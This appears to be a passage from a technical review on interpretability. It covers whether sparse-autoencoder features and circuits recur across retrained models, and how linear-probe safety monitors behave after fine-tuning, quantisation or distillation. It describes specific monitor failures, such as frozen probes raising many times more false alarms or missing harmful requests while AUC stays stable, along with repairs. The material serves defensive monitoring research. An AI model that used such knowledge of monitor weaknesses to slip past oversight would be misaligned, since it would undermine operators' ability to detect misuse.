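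One remedy is to measure the deletion twice, first with the outputs of all later layers held at their original values and then with those layers free to respond. The first run gives the direct effect, and the difference between the runs gives the later layers' response. The later layers are compensating if their response has the opposite sign to the direct effect, and were using the deleted information if it has the same sign. In a related experiment, Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their noisy values while restoring earlier activations. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer brought the answer back, so those layers affect it mainly through the MLPs that follow.

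## Features and circuits in models trained again from scratch

Each direction, feature and edit described so far belonged to one set of trained parameters. If a company finds a refusal direction at layer 12 of its model and then trains a successor from new random parameters, the old vector will almost certainly fail in the successor, because the new model's activation space has different axes. The company would still want to know whether the new model has a counterpart of the direction, and whether the old vector can help find it.

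### Three forms of the universality hypothesis

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks trained on similar data converge on similar features and circuits. In a passage that Trott quotes, they write that if this hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that covers many models. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

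The strong form of the hypothesis is that separately trained models have the same components. For example, head 6 in layer 4 would do the same job in both models, or the same vector would represent weapons. Tools built for one model would then pass the frozen test on the other. The medium form is that the features are the same up to a rotation of the whole residual stream, so an old probe would work once a researcher had fitted that rotation. The weak form is only that both models contain parts that perform the same function. A researcher would have to find those parts again in each model, so only the refit and intervention tests should succeed.

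There is little reason to expect the same numbered attention heads to do the same job after a model is retrained from scratch. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model match adjectives to the nouns they modify. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so after retraining, heads 3 and 4 could just as well do this. The layer number is less arbitrary because layers run in a fixed order.

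Testing the other two forms is hard because the researcher's tools are also trained. If a feature in one model's SAE has no match in another model's SAE, the mismatch could come from the models or from the SAEs. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model fixed and retraining only the SAE.

### Retraining only the sparse autoencoder

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model and data, but with different random starting parameters, can learn substantially different features. They measured overall agreement by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one.

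Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. All of them saw the same activations in the same order, so only their starting parameters differed. The researchers took one SAE as the reference and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some decoder vector there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. A feature's reappearance rate is

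p = (number of other SAEs in which it reappears) / 95

A feature counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. The average rate was about 0.75. In this setting, 45–52% of features were stable and 8–10% were unstable, with ranges because the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

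Stable and unstable features respond to different kinds of text. An unstable feature might be active on words that start with "Tor", and a stable one on the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only the description, GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group 88% of the time.

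Stable features also matter more to the model's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on the result. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger set of unstable features was active more often in total. Each unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens, and each stable feature on 0.44%.

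The share of unstable features depends on depth. In GPT-2, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, 4.2% were unstable at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18. Stable features were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's dictionary, so some of the apparent change between neighbouring layers probably comes from the SAEs.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type and size of the SAE, so it isn't a property of the model alone. The SAEs in the main experiment keep the 64 strongest features per token. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features, had almost no unstable features at similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. In Pythia-160M, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features raised the unstable share at layer 7 from 6.2% to 46.8%.

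### Unstable features in a shared subspace

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Suppose part of what a model represents lies in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any vector in the plane with non-negative strengths, using at most two directions at a time. The same three directions rotated by 60 degrees can do this too. Each direction in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature reappears under the 0.7 rule, even though both dictionaries reconstruct the same plane perfectly.

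Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they covered a similar subspace from run to run.

In GPT-2, too, the subspace of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as for those of the first. But this subspace was much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension (a measure of how many directions the vectors substantially use) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance, so the GPT-2 result is less clear-cut than the artificial one. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

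Measuring feature stability also reveals a problem that automatic descriptions miss. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the features could still receive descriptions that predicted their activity well, but few of them reappeared across runs. A good way to compare features between two models is to train several SAEs on each and start with the features that recur.

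### Rotating one model onto another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines the medium form of universality in two kinds of model. The first is a toy transformer with two layers and about 104,000 parameters, which tracks nested brackets. The second is Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model that the research group EleutherAI has trained nine times on the same data from different random starts.

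The frozen test applies an SAE trained on one of the nine models to the activations of another. The score is the explained variance,

EV = 1 - (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Across the places McCann tested in Pythia-70m, the mean score ranged from 0.75 down to -2.11, and it was negative at every place from the third layer on. The SAE did worse there than a constant guess.

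McCann then recorded both models' activations on one batch of text, A_1 and A_2, and found the rotation R that minimises

||A_2 R - A_1||_F

After this rotation, the old SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85–0.99 on the second model. On toy models that shared only their training task, the same procedure raised explained variance from between -1.53 and -0.58 to about 0.97–0.99.

The rotations look random. For any rotation of d dimensions,

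||R - I||_F² = 2d - 2 tr(R)

where I leaves everything unchanged and tr(R) adds up how far each axis still points along itself. For a random rotation, tr(R) is close to 0, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.0 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99, and a finer comparison also found no difference from random rotations.

The axes rotate even within a single training run. Between the step 3,000 checkpoint of Pythia-70m and the last one, at step 143,000, the distance at layer 3 was 16.8. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72 between an axis's earlier and later directions. This change was still large enough that the frozen SAE scored -0.86 on the later checkpoint, compared with 0.73 after rotation.

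### How much of the match is about features

McCann concludes that SAE features are universal up to rotation, but the reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. On the toy model, SAEs also scored 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligned only the main directions of variation could therefore restore most of the score, even if the two models had different features.

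A better test is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and its activity in another was only 0.01–0.08 before rotation. Rotation raised this to 0.25–0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features, depending on the layer, then had a correlation above 0.5. Random matches would give a correlation near zero, so something does carry over between models, but rotation is not enough to match many of the features.

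Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder vectors without rotating either set. At the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93. If the two models' axes were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.2. McCann argues that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates, so a random rotation should disrupt the matches for both. Another possibility that needs to be ruled out is that the SAEs started from identical random parameters and many features barely moved during training, which would produce such matches whatever the models had learned.

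A more direct test would be to train SAEs on both models, rotate one dictionary and count the matches. Even SAEs trained on the same model don't agree fully, so the 0.75 average reappearance rate on GPT-2 is roughly the best result to expect.

The evidence on interventions is incomplete. McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names, and large versus small numbers in one Pythia-70m model, then added them to the others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether the effect reversed. The failure of unrotated vectors also doesn't establish that rotated ones would work.

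McCann also compared the importance of individual components in the toy model. The models behaved almost identically, but the effects of deleting components correlated at only 0.52–0.69 between models, even after McCann searched for the best alignment of their weights. We would expect this result if the weak form of universality holds and the strong form doesn't.

These results all come from very small models with the same architecture, width and training data. McCann proposes testing models with more than 10 billion parameters next. A rotation can't map between models of different widths, but McCann cites work by Chen and colleagues, who used more general linear maps to transfer SAEs between language models of different sizes. Rotations may also work less well between less closely related models. Activations that differ only by a rotation have a CKA score of 1, but the 14 language models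 that Usama and Chang compared averaged 0.274 in their later layers.

### Shared dimensions in vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of separately trained models, covering 162 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives. It describes each model by how similarly the model represents each pair of images. These similarities do not change when the activations rotate, so models can be compared even if their axes do not match.

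For each model, the researchers computed a table S of similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects and approximated it as

S ≈ WW'

where W has a row for each image, 50 columns, and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it. One column might have high values for animals and another for striped surfaces. The researchers paired the dimensions of every two models one to one. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 models, adjusted for the similarity that unrelated dimensions would have by chance.

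The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below what was possible. 80% of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

People who looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images by object or concept, sometimes together with appearance.

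These results come from the layer just before the output. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and found each time that the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret. The conceptual content of these dimensions increased with depth. Vision models may therefore agree at several depths but share different content at each, so a result about universality near the output does not show what they share in earlier layers.

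Universal dimensions were no more important to a model's similarity table than the others. A dimension's universality score was almost unrelated to how much accuracy the approximation lost when that dimension was removed (a rank correlation of 0.01). This differs from the SAE results, where stable features mattered much more, but the two studies measure different things. A feature that doesn't survive retraining of the SAE may come from the SAE rather than the model, while a dimension found in only one vision model may be an important part of how that model works.

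The researchers found no single design choice that explains universality. Some of their comparisons are too small to be conclusive, such as a comparison of nine models across three training objectives. The objective did matter among 23 networks with the same architecture and data. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Nearly all language models learn to predict the next token, so they might be more alike than vision models trained on such different tasks, but this study can't confirm that.

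### Circuits that keep their algorithm and change their heads

Researchers can compare circuits without matching any vectors, because they can identify an attention head by what it does. In the standard early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout 300 billion tokens of training.

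Their main example is a task whose prompts name two people and then repeat one of the names. In a prompt like "Mary and John sat down in the café, and John passed the menu to", the next word should be "Mary". At the end of training, Pythia-160m solves it roughly as follows.

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and it steers later heads away from the repeated name.
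3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On other prompts, successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head was in layer 5 for much of training. It lost this behaviour towards the end, as a head in layer 11, the last layer, began to show more of it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

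To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of the three steps contributed at different checkpoints. For example, they disrupted the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting every input to the name movers. These shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

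The larger models used much the same algorithm, but those with 410 million parameters or more also had duplicate-token heads, which find repeated words directly. Pythia-160m relied on induction heads for this. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size across four tasks. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in the circuit that earlier researchers described in GPT-2 Small, but they help in Pythia, a different family of models.

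This is good evidence for the weak form of universality on one simple task. It is less informative about harder tasks, where more methods are possible. With a share of 50%, other paths could also have changed unnoticed, and the researchers tracked the algorithm in detail only for the task with two names. All the models came from one family and had the same training data. Checkpoints of one run are not independent retrainings, so the comparison between sizes is more relevant to a company that trains a new model from scratch.

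### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

If circuits are similar across sizes, researchers could study a small model and predict where to look in a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn this mapping. They started with a list s of importance scores for the small model's attention heads and MLPs, 528 of them in a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters. A matrix W turns these into scores for the 700 components of a 3-billion-parameter model:

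m = σ(sW)

where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then ran the large model on a corrupted prompt and partly restored each component j to its activation on the original prompt:

new activation = m_j × original + (1 - m_j) × corrupted

They adjusted W to bring the model's output close to its normal output while restoring as few components as possible. In the most demanding test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

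The score measures how much of the complete model's performance a circuit recovers, from 0 (no better than the corrupted model) to 1 (full recovery), averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained W scored 0.25. On the held-out tasks, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3-billion-parameter model.

The direct method is a weak standard of comparison here. On addition and subtraction, where the predicted circuits had their largest advantage (0.51 and 0.49), it scored 0.26 and 0.25, about the same as the untrained W. The direct method did better on the two sets of science questions.

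With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the direct method worked well, scoring 1.02 on multiple-choice questions. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can do slightly better than the complete model. The best circuits predicted from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models scored only 0.51 and 0.46. Shao and colleagues describe this as recovering 50% and 45% of the direct result, but the untrained W would recover 25% by that measure. The predicted circuits achieved about a third and a quarter of the direct method's improvement over the untrained W. For the three pairs of Qwen-2.5 models, the same calculation gives only 6–14%.

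The controls show that the learned mapping, W, matters for the smaller Llama pair. The intact method's performance on held-out tasks was 0.31–0.51. Shuffling the columns of W, so that scores went to the wrong components of the large model, reduced it to 0.25–0.30, and shuffling the small model's scores reduced it to 0.25–0.40.

It is less clear how much the small model contributed. W learns by intervening on the large model, so it could learn which of that model's components are useful for most tasks and favour them every time. Shuffling the scores would disrupt these general predictions too, so it can't rule this out. A better control would give W the same average scores for every task. If the predictions stayed equally good, the small model's task-specific circuits would be adding nothing.

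Another control, which involved no learning, assigned each layer's scores to the layers of the large model at the nearest relative depth. It scored 0.25 on all six tasks, no better than the untrained W, so it didn't help find the circuit. The score doesn't prove that the control chose the wrong layers, because relative depth alone can't identify the right heads within a layer.

### The same layer in a deeper model

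Trott gives five criteria for matching components: function, depth, timing in training, connections, and region of weight or activation space. What counts as "the same layer" also depends on which criterion is used. McCann's rotations concern the region of weight or activation space, and the work of Tigges and colleagues mainly concerns function.

A similar depth can itself mean two things. If a model has L_A layers and another has L_B, a finding at layer l of the first could correspond to layer l of the second, or to the layer at the same relative depth:

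l_B = l_A × L_B / L_A

In a hypothetical example, model A has 12 layers and model B has 36. A researcher locates three functions in A, then searches for them in every layer of B.

| Function | Layer in A | Same number in B | Same relative depth in B | Where the search finds it in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the pieces of a word | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Recalling a fact about the subject | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
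| Lowering the scores of unlikely tokens | 11 | 11 | 33 | 35 |

Joining word pieces might take two steps in a model of any size, in which case the layer number is the right guide. Recall might spread out as the model gets deeper, in which case relative depth is the right guide. The last function might always happen one layer before the end, in which case neither rule works. A researcher who checked only layer 6 of B, the deeper model, would wrongly report that it doesn't recall facts as A does, because recall happens at layer 18 in B.

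Trott studied the position and timing of one of the simplest components, the head that attends to the previous token, which is the first half of the induction circuit. These heads appeared at a similar time in all nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise sharply at about the same step and then level off will correlate highly, so the shared timing is more informative than the exact correlations.

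Their positions varied more. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the strongest such head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. Across model sizes, the positions were not very consistent, though they tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so heads in different positions might also differ in what they contribute to the model's predictions.

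Relative depth is still a sensible first guess for where to look, because Lad and colleagues' four stages seem to occupy similar fractions of models of different sizes. But the relative depth that Arditi and colleagues selected for refusal varied widely even among three Llama-2 models, and the successor role in Pythia-160m moved from the middle of the model to the last layer during one training run. A company looking for its old refusal direction in a new model could start at the same relative depth, or at the layer with the highest CKA score, then refit the direction and intervene at the layers on either side.

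The connections between components can narrow the search. An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, so it has to be in a later layer. If the previous-token head in a 36-layer model is in layer 10, the induction head that depends on it can't be in the first ten layers, whatever its relative depth was in the old model.

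## Safety monitors after the model is fine-tuned

The company in the last section had to find its old direction again in a model trained from scratch. More often, a company fine-tunes the model it already has, or compresses it to make it cheaper to run. The activation space then stays roughly the same, and a safety monitor built on it can keep running without being refit. After the update, such monitors often still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but they can also raise many times more false alarms. AUC doesn't show this increase because it measures only the ranking.

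### A probe with an alarm threshold

An activation monitor is typically a linear probe at one layer. It computes a score for each request and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T:

s = w·h + b, with an alarm if s ≥ T

Monitoring with a probe adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations h that the probe reads. Having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the computation, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study on deploying probes against misuse.

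The company chooses T using harmless requests. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it could score 1,000 of them and set T so that ten score T or higher. The rate has to be low because nearly all requests are harmless. With a million harmless requests a day, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms and a 15% rate produces 150,000. A single false flag can interrupt a harmless session, so *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds for whole interactions instead of single messages.

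When the model changes, w, b, T and the choice of layer all stay the same, but h doesn't. Two kinds of change are especially common. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and aims to keep the model's outputs the same. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

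W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices B and A have a width of 16, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The company can keep this addition separate, as an adapter, or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the frozen test on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. There were four monitors:

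- The harmfulness monitor detects harmful prompts.
- The privacy monitor detects personal information.
- The refusal-compliance monitor separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing a computer process.
- The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones in prompts built from templates.

For each monitor, Duan trained five linear probes at each of layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using the last token of the prompt and overlapping samples of the training data. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), merged versions of those adapters, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Duan calls each combination a cell and counts a fall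 in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

Quantisation caused a big drop in 1.9% of cells, LoRA in 43.3%, merged LoRA in 43.2% and QLoRA in 53.8%. After each of the three kinds of fine-tuning, 13.75% of cells had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, but no cell fell that low after quantisation. LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cells whether the adapter was separate or merged, so the damage comes from the change to the weights, not from how the company serves the model.

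Quantisation did little damage at any of the six layers. LoRA lowered the AUC at most of them, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle, where harmfulness probes often score best. The median fall after LoRA was only 0.037, but some combinations of monitor and layer lost much more. Mostly the same ones failed under different adapters.

Results varied more between monitors than between layers. The table gives medians and rates over all twelve updates. Its recall column shows the change in the share of positive examples each monitor catches when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

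| Monitor | AUC before | Change in AUC | Change in recall | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | -0.089 | -6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | -0.024 | -10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | -0.014 | -11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | -0.005 | -3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells involve quantisation, which caused only 16 big drops across all four monitors. The privacy monitor had 360 big drops, so fine-tuning caused at least 344 of them, or 82% of that monitor's 420 fine-tuning cells. For the refusal-compliance monitor, the share is at most 12%.

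The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell very little, but its recall fell by nearly 12 points. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can barely change even when performance drops on the few highest-scoring requests, which are the ones that matter for an alarm. The recall figures are noisy, though, since each test set has at most about 150 negative examples and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

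Duan suggests that the privacy monitor is fragile because it detects a narrow feature, the presence of specific personal details, which may lie along low-variance directions that are easy to displace. Training on privacy data may contribute, but it can't be the main cause, because the monitor lost a similar amount (0.13 to 0.15) under all three updates in Duan's repair experiments, including safety training.

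The number of cells makes the results look more certain than they are. The main benchmark has only eight fine-tuned adapters, four per model, and the five probes in each condition share most of their training data. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, more than half of the typical loss from LoRA. Another company's fine-tuning could easily give a rate well above or below 43%.

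### Refitting finds the information again

Duan also ran the refit test in 42 cells. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, an AUC that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to 0.898. The model usually still separates the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction that the old probe doesn't measure.

Fine-tuning can make information easier for probes to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes refitted on the open OLMo-3 models made fewer errors after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) than before it, whatever the number of labelled examples. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar gain for OLMo-2-7B on a task that requires recalling something from the prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning,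 the first stage of post-training, and then levelled off.

A probe can be refitted successfully even when the model's behavior has changed. In the same paper, an OLMo-3 model's recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend.

### Stable AUC, fifteen times the false alarms

A company uses T, not AUC, to decide which requests to block. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures what happens when T stays fixed too. The result can differ from what the AUC suggests. Suppose an update adds the same vector u to the activations of every request. Every score then changes by the same amount, c = w·u, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, as with a uniform shift between layers. But if c is positive, harmless requests that used to score just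 below T now set off the alarm.

For a numerical example, let harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have mean 2 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If the update adds 1.3 to every score,

false alarms: 1 - Φ(2.33) = 0.01 becomes 1 - Φ(2.33 - 1.3) = 0.15

harmful requests caught: 1 - Φ(2.33 - 2) = 0.37 becomes 1 - Φ(2.33 - 3.3) = 0.83

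where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, both times.

This is close to the largest rise Shire and Kim measured, which occurred when they moved a harmfulness monitor from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version.

| | Example, before | Example, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1% | 15% | 1.01% | 15.12% |
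| Harmful requests caught | 37% | 83% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

Shire and Kim tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 main cases in all. They chose each probe's layer by its accuracy on the old model and set the alarm threshold T to give 1% false alarms. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 monitors would have passed Duan's criteria.

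The share of harmful requests the monitor caught fell in only one case, when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to version 0.2. It dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the monitor's AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Missing harmful requests is probably more dangerous than raising many false alarms, because operators are less likely to notice it.

Other layers had the same problem. In the nine cases from the first half of the study, the worst layer's false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 3 to 54. CKA wasn't much help in predicting these increases either. It stayed above 0.99 at every layer between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, even though the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

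A uniform shift is only part of the explanation, because an update can also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim modelled both effects by giving each old harmless score x a new value

x_new = μ_1 + (x - μ_0) σ_1/σ_0

where μ_0 and σ_0 are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ_1 and σ_1 are those after it. This predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73.0% for a shift alone. Among the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably, the figures were 77% and 41%.

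It isn't clear which updates are most likely to cause problems. Eight of the ten large rises in the false-alarm rate came from the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In that half, both versions were given the prompts as plain text, without the chat format that the tuned models normally get, which could have caused part of the shift. In the second half, the later stages of post-training changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. When Shire and Kim read the last token of the chat format instead of averaging over the user's message, no update in the second half doubled the rate, but two more cut it by at least half.

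The content of the training data seems to matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25 steps on either ordinary instructions or safety data. The false-alarm rate at the worst layer rose to 1.6 times its target with the ordinary instructions and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Training for longer didn't increase the damage. They trained only one adapter on each dataset.

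### Probes moved to distilled models

Distillation, here meaning fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, changes a model much more than a small adapter does. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. Tsatsos then ran each probe, unchanged, on two models derived from its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with about 800,000 training examples.

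Distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 30 to 35 degrees, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. Yet the AUC changed by only -0.011 to +0.027 on new types of prompt from the same collection, and by -0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

This is partly because a 30-degree turn isn't very large. By the formula used earlier for directions that turn with depth, a frozen probe would keep 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. A probe measures only movement along its own vector w, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output.

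The successors were also slightly easier to classify than the base models, which offset some of the loss. The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than probes trained on the successors, so refitting would have helped a little in every case.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated drift by perturbing the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. A perturbation they equate with a turn of about one degree cut the classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. Real updates turned Tsatsos's directions by at least 17 degrees with almost no loss in performance, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Artificial perturbations may also be a poor model of what training does.

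Tsatsos's probes also had the threshold problem. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68%. The threshold was not chosen to give a particular false-alarm rate, and these prompts are unusually difficult, but the pattern matches Shire and Kim's results.

### Why some studies find larger AUC losses

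These results seem hard to reconcile with Duan's, where small adapters often reduced a probe's performance by 0.05 or more. One likely reason is the choice of layer. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, used the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers. Shire and Kim also found larger losses, up to 0.106, outside their chosen layers. When the classes are far apart at a layer, a probe can be slightly off and still separate them.

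Duan's probes also read only one token and were trained on at most 700 prompts, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens and were trained on 3,200. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, the AUC fell by a median of about 0.009, a quarter of the drop Duan reported. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap.

What a monitor detects doesn't by itself determine whether it stays accurate after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning recipe evidently matters too. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable of the four, used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's probes, which also transferred well. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* used this collection as well, with Duan's six layers and one of Duan's models, Qwen2.5-7B, and its ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUC on average after fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples of refusals.

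### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose T again. This requires no new labels and does not change the probe. In the worked example, raising T from 2.33 to 3.63 restores exactly the old behaviour. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases from the first half of their study, and the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

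The reset restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. The Mistral monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it, and 35.1% after the reset. The rise to 79.1% came mostly from flagging far more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones. The new threshold will be wrong if the stored prompts don't resemble the harmless requests that the monitor will receive.

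A company can use the same prompts to check whether a monitor needs repair. Shire and Kim compared 156 combinations of update and layer and classed a monitor as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. They identified 93.6% of the damaged monitors and correctly cleared 88.6% of the rest by counting how many stored prompts set off the alarm before and after the update. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria identified 1.9% of the damaged monitors.

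Duan also tried to predict AUC losses before running the updated model, using properties of the probe, the layer and the type of update. For an unfamiliar type of update, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unfamiliar model, they were barely better than the averages. The predictions could help a company with hundreds of monitors decide which to check first, but for a single monitor it's easier to score the stored prompts.

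### Realignment, and an apparent conflict

Resetting T can't help if the ranking itself has deteriorated. Realignment tries to repair the ranking by translating the new activations back into the old coordinates. The company runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, giving pairs h_i (old) and h'_i (new), and fits a matrix M that makes

Σ_i ||M h'_i - h_i||²

small. The old probe then reads Mh' instead of h'. This is the same idea as fitting a rotation between two separately trained models, except that the two versions are much more alike to begin with.

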